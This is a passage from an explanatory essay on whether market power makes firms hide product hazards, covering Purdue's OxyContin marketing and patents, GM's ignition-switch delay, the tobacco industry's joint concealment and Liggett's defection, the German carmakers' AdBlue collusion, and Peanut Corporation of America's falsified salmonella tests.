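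Alpert and colleagues conclude that Purdue's marketing explains most of the lasting difference in deaths between the five states and the rest. The forms might have protected patients by making doctors cautious about all strong opioids, but all five states had dropped them by 2004, and the gap in deaths kept growing. Indiana and Michigan, which had dropped theirs in 1994, had almost the same rise in deaths as states that had never used them. A general difference in demand for opioids is also an unlikely explanation, because sales of hydrocodone, a similar opioid that the forms mostly did not cover, were nearly identical in the two groups.

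The evidence on marketing is less direct because Alpert and colleagues had no figures for Purdue's spending in each state at the launch. They relied on Purdue's plans and on records showing that, from 2013 to 2016, its payments to doctors for promoting OxyContin were 44 to 71 percent higher per person in the states without the forms. The comparison with states that had stopped using the forms also rests on only two states.

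The study measures the effect of introducing and marketing OxyContin, not of concealment. It compares places where Purdue promoted the drug heavily with places where it promoted it less. An honest campaign would also have increased prescriptions, so the study cannot show how many people would have lived if Purdue had told doctors the truth.

### Purdue's market share and its patents

Purdue has argued that it was too small a seller to have caused the opioid crisis. In a Massachusetts court in 2019, its lawyers cited DEA data showing that it had sold 3.3 percent of prescription opioid pills between 2006 and 2012. That figure does not account for the strength of each pill. An 80 mg OxyContin tablet is equivalent to 120 mg of morphine, while a 5 mg Vicodin (hydrocodone) tablet is equivalent to 5 mg. When the non-profit newsroom ProPublica weighted the same data by strength in *Data Touted by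 OxyContin Maker to Fight Lawsuits*, Purdue's share rose to 16 percent.

| Share of US sales of oxycodone and hydrocodone, 2006–2012 | Purdue | SpecGx | Actavis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of pills | 3.3% | 37.7% | 34.6% |
| By amount and strength of opioid | 16% | 29% | 30.4% |

The weighted share matters more for harm, because overdose risk rises with dose. Neither share measures market power, which depends on how much Purdue could charge. According to Purdue's internal records, OxyContin had more than 28 percent of the market by sales value in every year from 2008 to 2018. If Purdue supplied 16 percent of the opioid and took 28 percent of the revenue, it charged more than its rivals for the same amount of drug. This comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different years and perhaps different products.

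Purdue could charge more for OxyContin because its patents stopped others from copying the slow-release tablet, though buyers could still get ordinary oxycodone for less. When generic copies of OxyContin came on the market, sales of the brand fell from $1.3 billion in 2005 to $752 million in 2006. Purdue sued the makers for patent infringement and gradually forced the copies out, and sales reached $2.3 billion in 2008. The drop is better evidence of market power than any market share figure because it shows how much Purdue lost when buyers had a close substitute.

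Purdue's patents protected OxyContin's slow-release feature, and its false claims were about that same feature. Purdue told doctors that slow release made oxycodone less addictive, which gave them a reason to see ordinary tablets as a poor substitute. As with Vioxx, an honest account of the risk would have weakened the firm's pricing power as well as its sales.

Rival opioid makers had a reason to contradict Purdue, which was calling their products more addictive than OxyContin. But Alpert and colleagues found that after 1996, prescriptions for other oxycodone products also rose in states that didn't require triplicate prescription forms. If Purdue's campaign made doctors more comfortable with opioids in general, its rivals may have gained more from the false reassurance than they lost.

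### When Purdue argued that its own drug was unsafe

In April 2010 the FDA approved a new version of OxyContin that was harder to crush and difficult to inject because it turned into a gel in water. By August Purdue had stopped shipping the original. Its patent on the original was due to expire in April 2013, and other companies hoped to sell copies after that.

Under US law, a company can get approval for a generic drug without repeating the original trials if it shows that its product matches one on the FDA's list of approved drugs. If the maker has withdrawn the listed drug for safety or effectiveness reasons, the FDA removes it from the list and can't approve copies. Law firms and consultants petitioned the FDA to decide whether Purdue had withdrawn the original OxyContin for other reasons, in which case the agency could still have approved generics.

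Purdue pressed for the opposite finding, according to RAPS, a professional society for specialists in drug regulation. In a letter of 19 March 2013, Purdue told the FDA that the original OxyContin was open to abuse and that no label or safety programme could make its benefits outweigh its risks. The letter appears in the FDA's *Purdue Pharma L.P.; Withdrawal of Approval of a New Drug Application* (2013).

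On 16 April, the day the patent expired, the FDA ruled that Purdue had withdrawn the original OxyContin for reasons of safety or effectiveness. It barred generic copies from companies such as Teva and Impax. Purdue said it was "gratified", according to Healthcare Packaging. On the same day, the FDA let Purdue describe the new tablet's resistance to abuse on its label. The 1995 label had contained only a belief about abuse, but laboratory and clinical tests supported the new claim.

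The FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products* (2013) found that the original and reformulated versions relieved pain equally well but that the original was easier to inject or snort. Studies of drug users suggested, but did not confirm, that the new version reduced these kinds of abuse. The FDA concluded that the original's benefits "no longer" outweighed its risks. Purdue could consistently have believed that the original was worth selling until something safer existed, but its own study had shown years earlier how easily an abuser could extract the drug.

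Disclosing a hazard usually reduces a firm's profit, but in this episode Purdue stood to gain from confirming one. In 2001, a frank account of addiction would have reduced sales of its only version of OxyContin. By 2013 it no longer sold the original, and confirming the danger would protect the new version from cheaper competitors. The fall in sales in 2006 suggests how much revenue Purdue could have lost to generic copies. The companies that wanted to sell copies stood to gain from a finding that the original was not withdrawn for safety reasons.

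A firm with market power is therefore likely to reveal a hazard in an old product when rivals are about to sell that product and the firm controls a safer replacement. Disclosure is more likely if a regulator can respond by banning the old product. Before the firm has a replacement, it has an incentive to conceal the hazard, and it may also have a reason to delay disclosure until its old patent is about to expire.

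However, the FDA does not always accept that a drug was withdrawn for safety or effectiveness reasons. In June 2013 it rejected that explanation for another slow-release opioid in its *Determination That OPANA ER (Oxymorphone Hydrochloride) Drug Products*. The advantage of a new version can also be temporary. In 2026 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that one of Purdue's patents on the harder-to-abuse version of OxyContin was invalid, according to Law360's *Fed. Circ. Panel Backs Invalidation Of OxyContin Patent*.

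## General Motors and the ignition switch: what the investigations show

Unlike Merck and Purdue, which each had a patent on the drug whose dangers they played down, General Motors (GM) sold its small cars in competition with most other large carmakers. In February 2014 it began a recall that grew to about 2.6 million cars, mainly Chevrolet Cobalts and other small models from 2003 to 2007, because the ignition switch could slip and leave the front airbags without power. A GM engineer had approved the switch in 2002 although it failed the company's own specification.

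### How the switch disabled the airbags

A small spring-loaded plunger holds the ignition switch in the "run" position. GM's specification required a torque, or twisting force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the switch from "run" to "accessory", about what a 300-gram weight would exert hanging 5 centimetres from the centre of the lock. The plunger in the faulty switch was too short to provide that resistance, so a heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn the key.

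When the switch slipped, the engine stopped and the driver lost power steering and power brakes. The airbag control module also lost power, so the airbags could fail to open in a crash. The key made a slip more likely because its ring ran through a slot and could slide to one side, where its weight had more leverage. GM's engineers considered replacing the slot with a round hole, which would have kept the ring nearer the centre and cost less than a dollar a car, but they did not make the change until the 2010 Cobalt.

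### From the first tests to the recall

In 2015 GM accepted a statement of facts, which prosecutors attached to the *Verified Complaint* (2015) of the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. In tests in 2001 and early 2002, the supplier that made the switch repeatedly found that it turned too easily. The supplier warned the GM engineer in charge that a stronger switch could strain other components, cost more and delay production. He replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM began selling the Saturn Ion with the switch in 2002 and the Cobalt in 2004.

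Drivers soon reported that their engines were cutting out on the road. In November 2004 GM opened the first of six engineering inquiries, and closed it four months later because no remedy was "an acceptable business case". The engineers treated a stall as an inconvenience because they believed the driver could still steer to the side of the road. They did not realise that these stalls also disabled the airbags, although some GM employees had understood the connection since 2001. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance thought that losing power steering and brakes could be dangerous and that GM should fix the fault whatever it cost, but he did not persuade his colleagues.

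According to *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014), GM told its dealers, but not its customers, about the problem in February 2005. That June, two of its safety executives drove a Cobalt and found that a knee could turn the car off. GM then publicly advised drivers to take unneeded items off their key rings and told a newspaper that it did not consider the problem a safety issue. It also offered an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole, but only to customers who complained. About 430 customers had received one by 2014.

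In April 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a longer plunger for new cars. Against GM's normal practice, he kept the old part number, so nobody could tell the two switches apart without opening them. GM's investigators later noticed that the airbag failures seemed confined to older Cobalts but could not work out why. In 2012, when one of them asked, the engineer said that nothing relevant had changed.

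A 37-year-old mother died in an Ion in July 2004, and a 16-year-old girl died in a Cobalt a year later. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, a police officer reported that the switch appeared to have disabled the airbags. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion in April 2007 and cited GM's own bulletin to dealers.

GM's engineers made the connection five years later. In 2012 a group of them went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault, noticed how easily a Cobalt's key turned, and measured the force needed to turn it with fish-weighing scales from a bait shop. That May, tests with better instruments confirmed the weakness.

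GM took about 20 more months to announce a recall. Its staff met at long intervals to find an affordable repair, make sure there would be enough parts, and explain why newer cars were unaffected. They held these discussions "offline", outside the formal recall process. Meanwhile dealers, who knew nothing of the danger, sold about 800 used cars with the faulty switch under a GM safety certificate that covered the ignition system.

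In November 2013, GM staff told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that the company took an average of 13 days to decide on a recall once a problem had entered the formal process. The ignition switch problem had entered that process two days earlier, after 804 days of investigation, and GM took 87 days to decide.

### Neglect or concealment

Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate the delayed recall, defended his findings at a June 2014 hearing, recorded in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). In 2015 prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with concealing the defect from NHTSA, and agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM kept to the terms of a settlement.

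| | Valukas's report, June 2014 | Prosecutors' agreement with GM, September 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Period | The whole delay, from the approval of the switch to the recall | Mainly spring 2012 to February 2014 |
| Conclusion | Incompetence and neglect, but no cover-up | GM hid the defect from the regulator and misled buyers |
| Evidence | About 350 interviews with some 230 people, and 41 million documents | Facts that GM admitted, some of them from its own investigation |
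| Investigators | A law firm that GM chose and paid | Federal prosecutors, the FBI and other agencies |

Valukas's account and the prosecutors' account describe many of the same events and hardly conflict on the years before 2012. They differ over whether the last part of the delay was deliberate. Valukas told the House committee that he had looked for anyone who knew of a safety problem and took steps to hide it. He would have counted deliberate delay as concealment, but he described an investigator who had no deadline and let the case wait its turn. The prosecutors concentrated on the supervisors and lawyers above that investigator. Those people knew of the danger, kept the case out of the recall process, and misled NHTSA about how promptly GM dealt with defects.

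The prosecutors' account is better supported for this period. GM had reasons to settle regardless of what had happened, so its admission is weaker evidence than a trial verdict would have been. But GM admitted to specific meetings and presentations, and the agreement names Valukas as one of GM's lawyers.

Valukas's closeness to GM is the obvious objection to his report. He was chairman of Jenner & Block, which Insurance Journal (2014) describes as GM's outside counsel. A blog post, New Economic Perspectives' *How Institutional Defects Get Ignored* (2014), points out that a former senior partner of the firm was GM's general counsel from 2006 to 2009, while the problem went unsolved. The post also quotes a law professor who thought Valukas would not sacrifice his reputation for GM. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), his findings were harsh enough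 that GM dismissed 15 employees, although he cleared its chief executive, Mary Barra, and its general counsel. He could not interview the supplier's staff, and none of the victims' lawyers he wrote to replied.

There is also evidence that GM staff hid the stalling problem before 2012. GM's February 2005 notice to dealers described the fault as a "stall". Later that year, the manager who controlled the wording of a more formal bulletin had that word removed to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, though he knew customers would use it. A dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found the bulletin. The manager does not seem to have connected the stalls with the airbags at the time, so he was hiding what he considered a minor fault from a regulator that might have disagreed.

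The Center for Auto Safety disputes that GM's managers could have thought stalls were harmless. In May 2004, a few months before the first inquiry into the Cobalt, a senior GM committee recalled some 2002 sport utility vehicles because they could stall. But GM issued the recall only after a long NHTSA investigation, and NHTSA itself accepted that stalls were not always safety defects. GM also discouraged plain language. ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* describes a 2008 presentation in which GM told employees to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design".

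### How a lawsuit exposed the changed part

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old from Georgia, died in March 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed. At a U.S. House hearing in April 2014, a congressman said that she had taken the car to a dealer because the engine kept cutting out, and that the dealer had only cleaned a fuel line.

Her family sued GM. An expert working for their lawyer took apart the switch from her car and one from a later Cobalt, and found that the later one had a longer plunger. In April 2013 the lawyer showed X-ray photographs of the two switches to the GM engineer who had approved the change. He denied knowing of any change. The next day he took two switches apart himself and saw the difference. He has said that he told two supervisors, who advised him to let the legal department handle it.

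GM then hired its own expert, and its investigator paused his work until the expert reported. A 23-year-old man died in a Cobalt in Quebec that June. In July the expert confirmed what the family's lawyer had shown, and GM's outside lawyers warned that a jury would find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM settled the case for $5 million at the end of August and announced the recall five months later.

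Valukas told the committee that the defect would have come to light without the lawsuit, because GM already had an investigation under way. That may be true, but GM's staff had known of the danger for a year by then. They had waited partly because they couldn't explain why newer cars were safe, and the family's lawyer gave them the explanation.

GM had already settled at least one other claim over a fatal Cobalt crash. In 2011 a GM engineer told the company's legal staff that the airbags in a Tennessee crash, which killed a nursing student, had failed because the switch was off. GM faced possible punitive damages and settled three months later. Such settlements are usually confidential, and even an open one avoids a trial where other victims could hear the evidence. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, secrecy weakens later cases by keeping evidence from other victims.

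Valukas searched the legal department's emails and interviewed GM's outside lawyers, and found no sign that the company had settled cases to hide the defect. Settlements can delay the discovery of a defect even when no one intends them to. The committee's chairman also complained that the report did not establish whether GM's lawyers had withheld documents from victims who were suing.

### What the regulator missed

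The TREAD Act, passed in 2000, was meant to alert NHTSA to problems like this. It requires carmakers to send the agency regular early-warning reports, which include summaries of deaths and injuries linked to their vehicles and the number of warranty claims.

NHTSA received only totals for GM's warranty claims, so it could not see that more than 130 came from drivers whose engines had cut out when they went over a bump or touched the key with a knee or leg. The agency's acting head, David Friedman, told the U.S. House of Representatives that he didn't know whether those details would have helped, because NHTSA had not linked the switch to the airbags.

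The death reports gave NHTSA more information. According to the Center for Auto Safety, GM sent 19 summaries of deaths between 2004 and 2007 that involved components probably connected to the switch, and NHTSA asked for the documents behind 17 of them. In May 2007 it requested GM's file on the Wisconsin crash, and it received a reply in June. By 2007, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014), the agency had the Wisconsin officer's report and three crash investigations it had commissioned. Valukas did not examine the early-warning reports, which the Center considers a serious omission.

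In 2007 the head of the NHTSA division that screens complaints proposed a formal investigation of the Cobalt's airbags. A panel rejected the proposal because the Cobalt's complaint rate was only slightly above the average for similar cars. Friedman said that about half of such proposals fail. But a congressman pointed out that in 2012 the agency opened an investigation of Hyundai airbags after a single complaint. NHTSA had also received more than 260 complaints over 11 years about the GM cars shutting off, though few of them mentioned airbags.

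PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* (2014) reports that a House committee's Republican majority thought NHTSA should have found the defect seven years before the recall. NHTSA's procedures probably contributed to the failure. Scovel's *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects* (2014) describes a 2011 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general, which found that the agency did not track whether its staff reviewed complaints on time and did not fully record why it declined to investigate.

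NHTSA failed to make the connection that GM missed, though it had no commercial reason to overlook it. This makes it more plausible that GM's staff did not know about the danger in 2007, but it doesn't help to explain their silence in 2012.

### The penalties and the number of deaths

GM paid a fine of $35 million, the most NHTSA could then impose for failing to report a defect. With yearly revenue of more than $150 billion, GM took in that much in about two hours. Its 2015 agreement with prosecutors cost it another $900 million. Congress had set no criminal penalty for reporting a defect late, so the prosecutors relied on laws against fraud and deceiving the government. Toyota had forfeited $1.2 billion in 2014 in a similar case about cars that accelerated unexpectedly.

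GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch, and later 15. Its victim compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, had confirmed 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries by September 2015, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015). The counts differ partly because GM included only crashes in which the switch might have stopped the front airbags from opening, while Feinberg decided for himself which claims qualified. GM's definition would leave out a death like Melton's, because her family alleged that the loss of power steering caused the crash and did not claim that the front airbags should have opened.

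### Dominance, bureaucracy or financial pressure

In 2012 GM was the world's largest carmaker, but it did not dominate the small-car market. Its share of US sales had been falling for decades, and buyers of cheap cars could easily choose a Honda or a Toyota instead. GM went bankrupt in 2009 and survived with about $50 billion of public money, according to an official quoted in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York).

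Competition did not expose the hazard, however, and none of the warnings in the agreed facts came from a rival. Rivals would have gained from revealing the fault, which was specific to GM, and any of them could have bought two Cobalts and compared the switches. But they would have had no particular reason to open the switch without the crash data, most of which GM and NHTSA held.

By 2012, GM also had little to gain from hiding the defect. It had stopped making all the affected models, so a recall would not have reduced new sales of those cars. GM would have had to pay for repairs and accept some damage to its reputation. That damage may have been small. An analyst quoted in Auto Remarketing's *House Lawmakers Question Barra Over Recall* found that shoppers' interest in GM brands had stayed fairly steady over the previous 60 days. The delay eventually cost GM the $900 million forfeiture,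 about $350 for each recalled car, plus compensation to victims, so a firm that had calculated these costs correctly would have recalled the cars.

Financial pressure explains the early decisions better. GM marketed these cars as affordable, and its engineers turned down remedies because of their cost. Valukas testified that they did so because they thought the problem was an inconvenience. But his report, as quoted in *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014), did not rule out that cost-cutting had delayed a solution. The early decisions fit Shleifer's argument that competition can push firms into bad conduct by squeezing their profits. The argument fits the later delay less well, because GM had by then emerged from bankruptcy with government help.

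Bureaucracy explains much of the delay between 2004 and 2011. A suspected defect had to pass through several committees before three vice presidents could order a recall. Barra described a habit that employees called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan that no one intended to carry out. One employee told Valukas that he was reluctant to press safety concerns because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so. Large firms are more likely than small ones to have such problems, whether or not they have market power.

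Even so, bureaucracy can't explain why GM's staff avoided their own recall process in 2012. They had quickly brought the fault to the first committee in 2005, when they thought it was harmless, but in 2012, when they knew it could kill people, they kept it from that committee until November 2013. By then the safety director and a senior lawyer were worrying about how the timeline of GM's response would look to NHTSA. They had the earlier neglect to hide, and it became harder to explain with each month of delay.

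## Cigarette makers: a few firms concealing together

General Motors hid a fault in its own cars, whereas the danger of cigarettes was common to every brand because it came from tobacco smoke itself. In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade organisations under a law against racketeering, accusing them of deceiving the public about smoking for decades. Together, the manufacturers held more than 85 percent of the US market.

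After a nine-month trial without a jury, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the companies had run a joint scheme to defraud smokers. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of her ruling in *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

### The agreement of 1953

In December 1953 the heads of all but one of the major cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Two studies had just linked smoking to lung cancer, and according to PBS's *A Council of War*, the executives feared for the industry's existence. Trinity College's *Fake News* names the absent company as Liggett, which joined the others later.

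The executives hired a public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton. According to Kessler's findings, as summarised in the Department of Justice's 2007 *Proof Brief for the United States of America*, the firm sought an understanding that no company would suggest its cigarettes were less risky than anyone else's. No company was to claim that a filter, a way of toasting the tobacco or a longer butt made its brand less likely to cause what the firm's memo called "you-know-what".

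On 4 January 1954 the companies published *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers*, a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans (UCSF Industry Documents Library, *Jan. 4, 1954*). They said they believed their products were not injurious to health and that there was no proof smoking caused lung cancer. They also announced a joint research committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran (Tobacco Tactics, *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*).

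By then the companies had identified many known carcinogens in cigarette smoke. In 1958 Philip Morris's research director wrote that evidence was building up that heavy smoking contributed to lung cancer. In 1962 scientists at R.J. Reynolds called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming". Yet in 1967 Philip Morris's general counsel said that nobody had found any ingredient in tobacco or smoke that caused human disease.

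Newspapers and magazines had been reporting the suspicion that smoking caused cancer since 1950. The companies couldn't hide that suspicion, but they did hide the fact that their own scientists agreed with it. In a 1972 memo that SourceWatch quotes, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

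Public doubt about the dangers of smoking was probably worth a lot to the industry. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) shows that cigarette consumption per person in the United States began its long decline after the Surgeon General endorsed the evidence of harm in 1964. That decline might have started earlier if the companies had confirmed the danger in 1954.

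From 1958 to 1999, six cigarette companies together gave the Tobacco Institute more than $600 million to reassure buyers, and their chief executives sat on its executive committee. In Glaeser and Ujhelyi's model, this kind of joint funding allows a few firms to mislead buyers nearly as much as a monopolist would.

The companies may also have agreed to limit what they learned. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham, Philip Morris's director of research, urged the company to study the biological effects of its own products so that it could respond to public health studies. According to SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development*, his memo alludes strongly to a rumoured "gentleman's agreement" that the big companies would not do such research in-house. Such an agreement would have made sense, because courts could not demand results from tests the companies had never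 run.

The evidence for this agreement is much weaker than the evidence for the 1953 one. If it existed, Philip Morris didn't keep to it strictly. By 1966 the company had a programme on the biological effects of smoke. The programme's director reported that cigarettes could cause serious lung damage, and marked the report "Not to be taken from this room".

A better-documented case comes from the industry's later work on secondhand smoke. According to the D.C. Circuit, the companies worried that their own studies would produce unfavourable results, so they created a joint centre to fund research that would look independent.

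### Why no large firm broke ranks

A company that published proof that cigarettes cause cancer would have lost customers and gained none, because smokers who believed it had no safe brand to switch to. Even a company with a safer cigarette could not have advertised it as safer without telling smokers that other cigarettes, including most of its own, were dangerous.

Suppose 400 of every 1,000 smokers buy from one company, and it announces a filter that removes much of what causes cancer. The news frightens a tenth of all smokers into quitting. The company now has 360 customers and its rivals have 540. To get back to 400, it must win 40 of its rivals' remaining customers, or about 7 percent. The rivals can prevent this by fitting similar filters, and then every company has fewer customers than before.

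A company with only 20 of the 1,000 smokers would lose two and could replace them by winning two of its rivals' remaining 882 customers, or about 0.2 percent. The larger a company's share, the more it loses by alarming smokers and the fewer rival customers it can attract, so large companies had the most reason to keep to the agreement.

Lawsuits gave all the cigarette makers another reason to conceal the harm. More than 100 smokers sued in the 1950s and 1960s, and the companies fought every claim, whatever the cost, until most plaintiffs gave up. Dahiya and Yermack point out that this strategy worked only if every company took part, because all of them had similar access to damaging papers. A company that admitted the harm would have invited lawsuits against itself and given evidence to people suing the others.

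Because there were so few companies, the agreement was easy to make and monitor. Five presidents could settle it in a hotel, and their successors met regularly through the Tobacco Institute, which trained company representatives in the common message. A company that broke the agreement would have had to do so in public, so the others would have noticed at once.

The companies still competed on health to some extent, by selling low-tar cigarettes to worried smokers as a less harmful choice, although they knew by the early 1970s that the benefit was unlikely. Smokers of these brands puffed more deeply and more often to get the nicotine they needed, so they took in more tar than advertised. The low-tar claim was safer for the industry than an honest comparison because it kept people smoking and each large company could offer a low-tar brand. Anyone who explained why the claim was false would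 have discredited all low-tar brands.

### How the silence ended

In 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that smokers could sue cigarette companies for concealing or misrepresenting the dangers of smoking, which made the companies' internal papers much more useful to plaintiffs. In April 1994 the heads of the companies swore before a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Later that year, papers from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies at the 1953 meeting, showed that it had known nicotine was addictive. A paralegal working for the company had taken the papers, and copies arrived unsolicited at the office of Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco.

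In May 1994 Mississippi sued the industry to recover what the state had spent treating sick smokers. By the end of June 1997, 39 states had done the same. The companies had usually defeated individual smokers by arguing that the smokers had chosen to take the risk, but a state had made no such choice. States could also afford a long case better than most smokers' lawyers could.

Liggett, the smallest of the main companies, was the first to settle. Lawsuits had strained it so badly that Philip Morris had been paying part of its legal fees, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tobacco Firm Settles Suits, Clears the Air*. In March 1996 its controlling owner, Bennett LeBow, settled a class action and the claims of five states. In March 1997 he settled with 22 states, and Liggett acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and is addictive. According to The New York Times (1997), Liggett also admitted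 that some tobacco marketing had targeted minors, promised to let employees testify against other companies, and agreed to pay a quarter of its pretax profits for 25 years.

The states settled with Liggett mainly to get evidence. PBS reported that their share of the company's pretax profits, a quarter, would have been worth nothing based on its 1996 results. Philip Morris obtained a temporary court order in North Carolina to block the release of Liggett's papers, according to The Independent.

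LeBow's change of mind doesn't seem to have come from conscience. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* reported that in sworn testimony in 1993 he had denied that tobacco was addictive and said he didn't know whether smoking caused lung cancer.

In the two days after the first settlement, the other tobacco companies lost more than $7 billion in market value, while Liggett's parent company, Brooke Group, gained $30 million. The other companies began talks with the states, and in November 1998 they agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years. To bring Liggett into that agreement, Philip Morris paid Brooke Group $300 million, nominally for three cigarette brands with 0.18 percent of the market. These figures suggest that the large companies could have profited from paying LeBow far more, and much earlier, to stay silent. Dahiya and Yermack are surprised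 that the companies didn't take his possible defection more seriously.

### Small share or weak finances

Liggett had about 2 percent of the market in 1995, so it received only a tiny part of the profits that the industry's silence protected. The states could also let such a small company off lightly in return for evidence against the others without giving up much money, whereas a similar deal with Philip Morris would have given up most of the money they wanted.

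Liggett's small market share alone can't explain why it changed sides in 1996, because it was already small when LeBow bought it in 1986 and it stood with the rest of the industry in court for the next ten years. By 1996 its finances and the legal danger had both got worse. A restructuring in 1990 had loaded Liggett with $300 million of debt, and by 1995 Brooke Group was barely breaking even, while its rivals earned excellent margins. LeBow said that the 1997 deal removed the threat of "potentially bankrupting judgments". The rule for when hiding pays therefore favored disclosure, because Liggett had almost no profit to lose by disclosing and a court judgment against it for hiding could bankrupt it.

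Dahiya and Yermack put most weight on this combination of debt and ownership. LeBow owned 56.5 percent of Brooke Group, so he would collect most of the gains if his gamble succeeded, while its creditors would bear most of the losses if it failed. The same gamble would have made little sense for a profitable company with few debts and many shareholders.

LeBow was also trying to take over RJR Nabisco, the owner of R.J. Reynolds, and the 1996 settlement would have covered any merger partner with up to 30 percent of the market. A merged company would have fallen just below that limit. The takeover bid explains some of the terms, but LeBow made his larger concessions in 1997, after RJR's shareholders had rejected him.

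Liggett's small market share explains why it could get such good terms, but its debts and the state lawsuits better explain why it accepted them when it did. Because only one company defected, we can't tell whether a healthy company with 2 percent of the market, or a nearly bankrupt one with 20 percent, would have done the same.

### The German carmakers' agreement on emissions

A European case suggests that a large and profitable firm will also defect if the reward is big enough. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, on cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by telling the Commission about the collusion.

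Diesel cars can remove harmful nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. More AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but requires a bigger tank or more frequent refills. The carmakers met from 2009 to 2014 to discuss the technology, and agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached a common understanding of how much AdBlue cars would use. Each could then be confident that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required.

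The carmakers' offence was to limit a safety improvement. The Commission did not accuse them of hiding a hazard, and it had no evidence that they had coordinated their use of illegal devices to cheat emissions tests, which was a separate scandal. In the cigarette case, by contrast, Kessler found that the companies had hidden the danger but that the government had failed to prove they had deliberately held back less hazardous designs.

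The two agreements nevertheless had a similar purpose. The cigarette companies promised not to claim that their brands were safer, and the carmakers removed the risk that a rival would make its cars cleaner. If one firm had done better, buyers or regulators might have demanded the same from the rest.

### What a small number of firms makes easier

Both industries had few enough firms for their representatives to meet, agree and check on one another. Firms in both still competed in other ways. Cigarette companies competed hard for market share while taking a common public position on cancer, so competition for customers does not guarantee that firms will compete to warn them of a danger.

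Firms whose products share a hazard may keep quiet about it without any agreement, as Merck and Pfizer perhaps did over Vioxx and Celebrex. An agreement matters more when one firm would gain by disclosing the hazard, as a cigarette company with a credible filter might have.

Neither case shows whether a single dominant firm would have concealed more. A monopolist needs no agreement and has no rival that can hand over documents in exchange for a lenient settlement. But its employees can still leak and states can still sue it, so two of the three routes by which the truth about cigarettes came out would have remained. The cases also don't show how an industry of 50 firms would have behaved. So many firms would find secret agreements harder to keep, though they might not need them.

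Investigators learned of these agreements only because industry insiders revealed them, and the record may still be incomplete. During the tobacco lawsuit, the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because 11 of its senior managers had violated an order to preserve documents, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

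## Small firms that concealed and large firms that disclosed

### What the famous cases leave out

Merck, Purdue, General Motors and the cigarette companies are famous because each hid a hazard and was found out. Counting cases like these can't show whether market power makes concealment more likely, because the count leaves out firms that were never caught, and firms that promptly disclosed a fault rarely attract much attention. Large firms also draw more reporters, prosecutors and lawyers than small ones, partly because they can afford large settlements.

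Suppose that 100 firms with market power and 100 firms without it each discover a hazard, and 30 firms in each group hide it. If outsiders eventually expose half of the hidden hazards in the first group and a sixth in the second, the public will hear of 15 cases of concealment by firms with market power and 5 by firms without it, so market power will seem to triple the chance of concealment even though it has no effect.

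Counting only exposed cases can also understate the effect of market power. If 60 powerful firms and 30 firms from an equally large group of others hide the hazard, and outsiders expose a quarter of the powerful firms' secrets and half of the others', the public will hear of 15 cases from each group. Market power will seem not to matter, although it has doubled the rate of concealment.

| | Concealed the hazard | Disclosed it promptly |
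|---|---|---|
| Market power | Merck, Purdue, the large cigarette companies | Johnson & Johnson (Tylenol) |
| Little market power | General Motors (small cars), Peanut Corporation of America, Ranbaxy | Many routine recalls |

The usual examples are in the top left cell. People often put General Motors there too, but it belongs in the row below because it did not dominate the small-car market.

### Peanut Corporation of America

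Peanut Corporation of America processed less than 2 percent of the US peanut supply, according to *Peanut Outlook* (Wittenberger and Dohlman, 2010). It sold peanut paste, peanut butter and roasted peanuts in small batches to many food manufacturers, and in bulk to cafeterias and nursing homes. Large manufacturers usually process their own peanuts, so the company had little power over its prices.

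Several customers required a certificate with each batch showing that it had tested negative for bacteria. In *Parnell v. United States* (Carnes, 2025), a federal appeals court summarised the trial evidence. Stewart Parnell, the company's owner, and his brother Michael, a broker, knowingly shipped untested products with fraudulent certificates. When some of those batches later tested positive for salmonella, they did not tell the customers. Stewart also had contaminated batches retested until a result came back negative. A negative retest proves very little, because the bacteria spread unevenly through food. If one sample in ten from a contaminated batch contains salmonella, a second test will miss it nine times out of ten.

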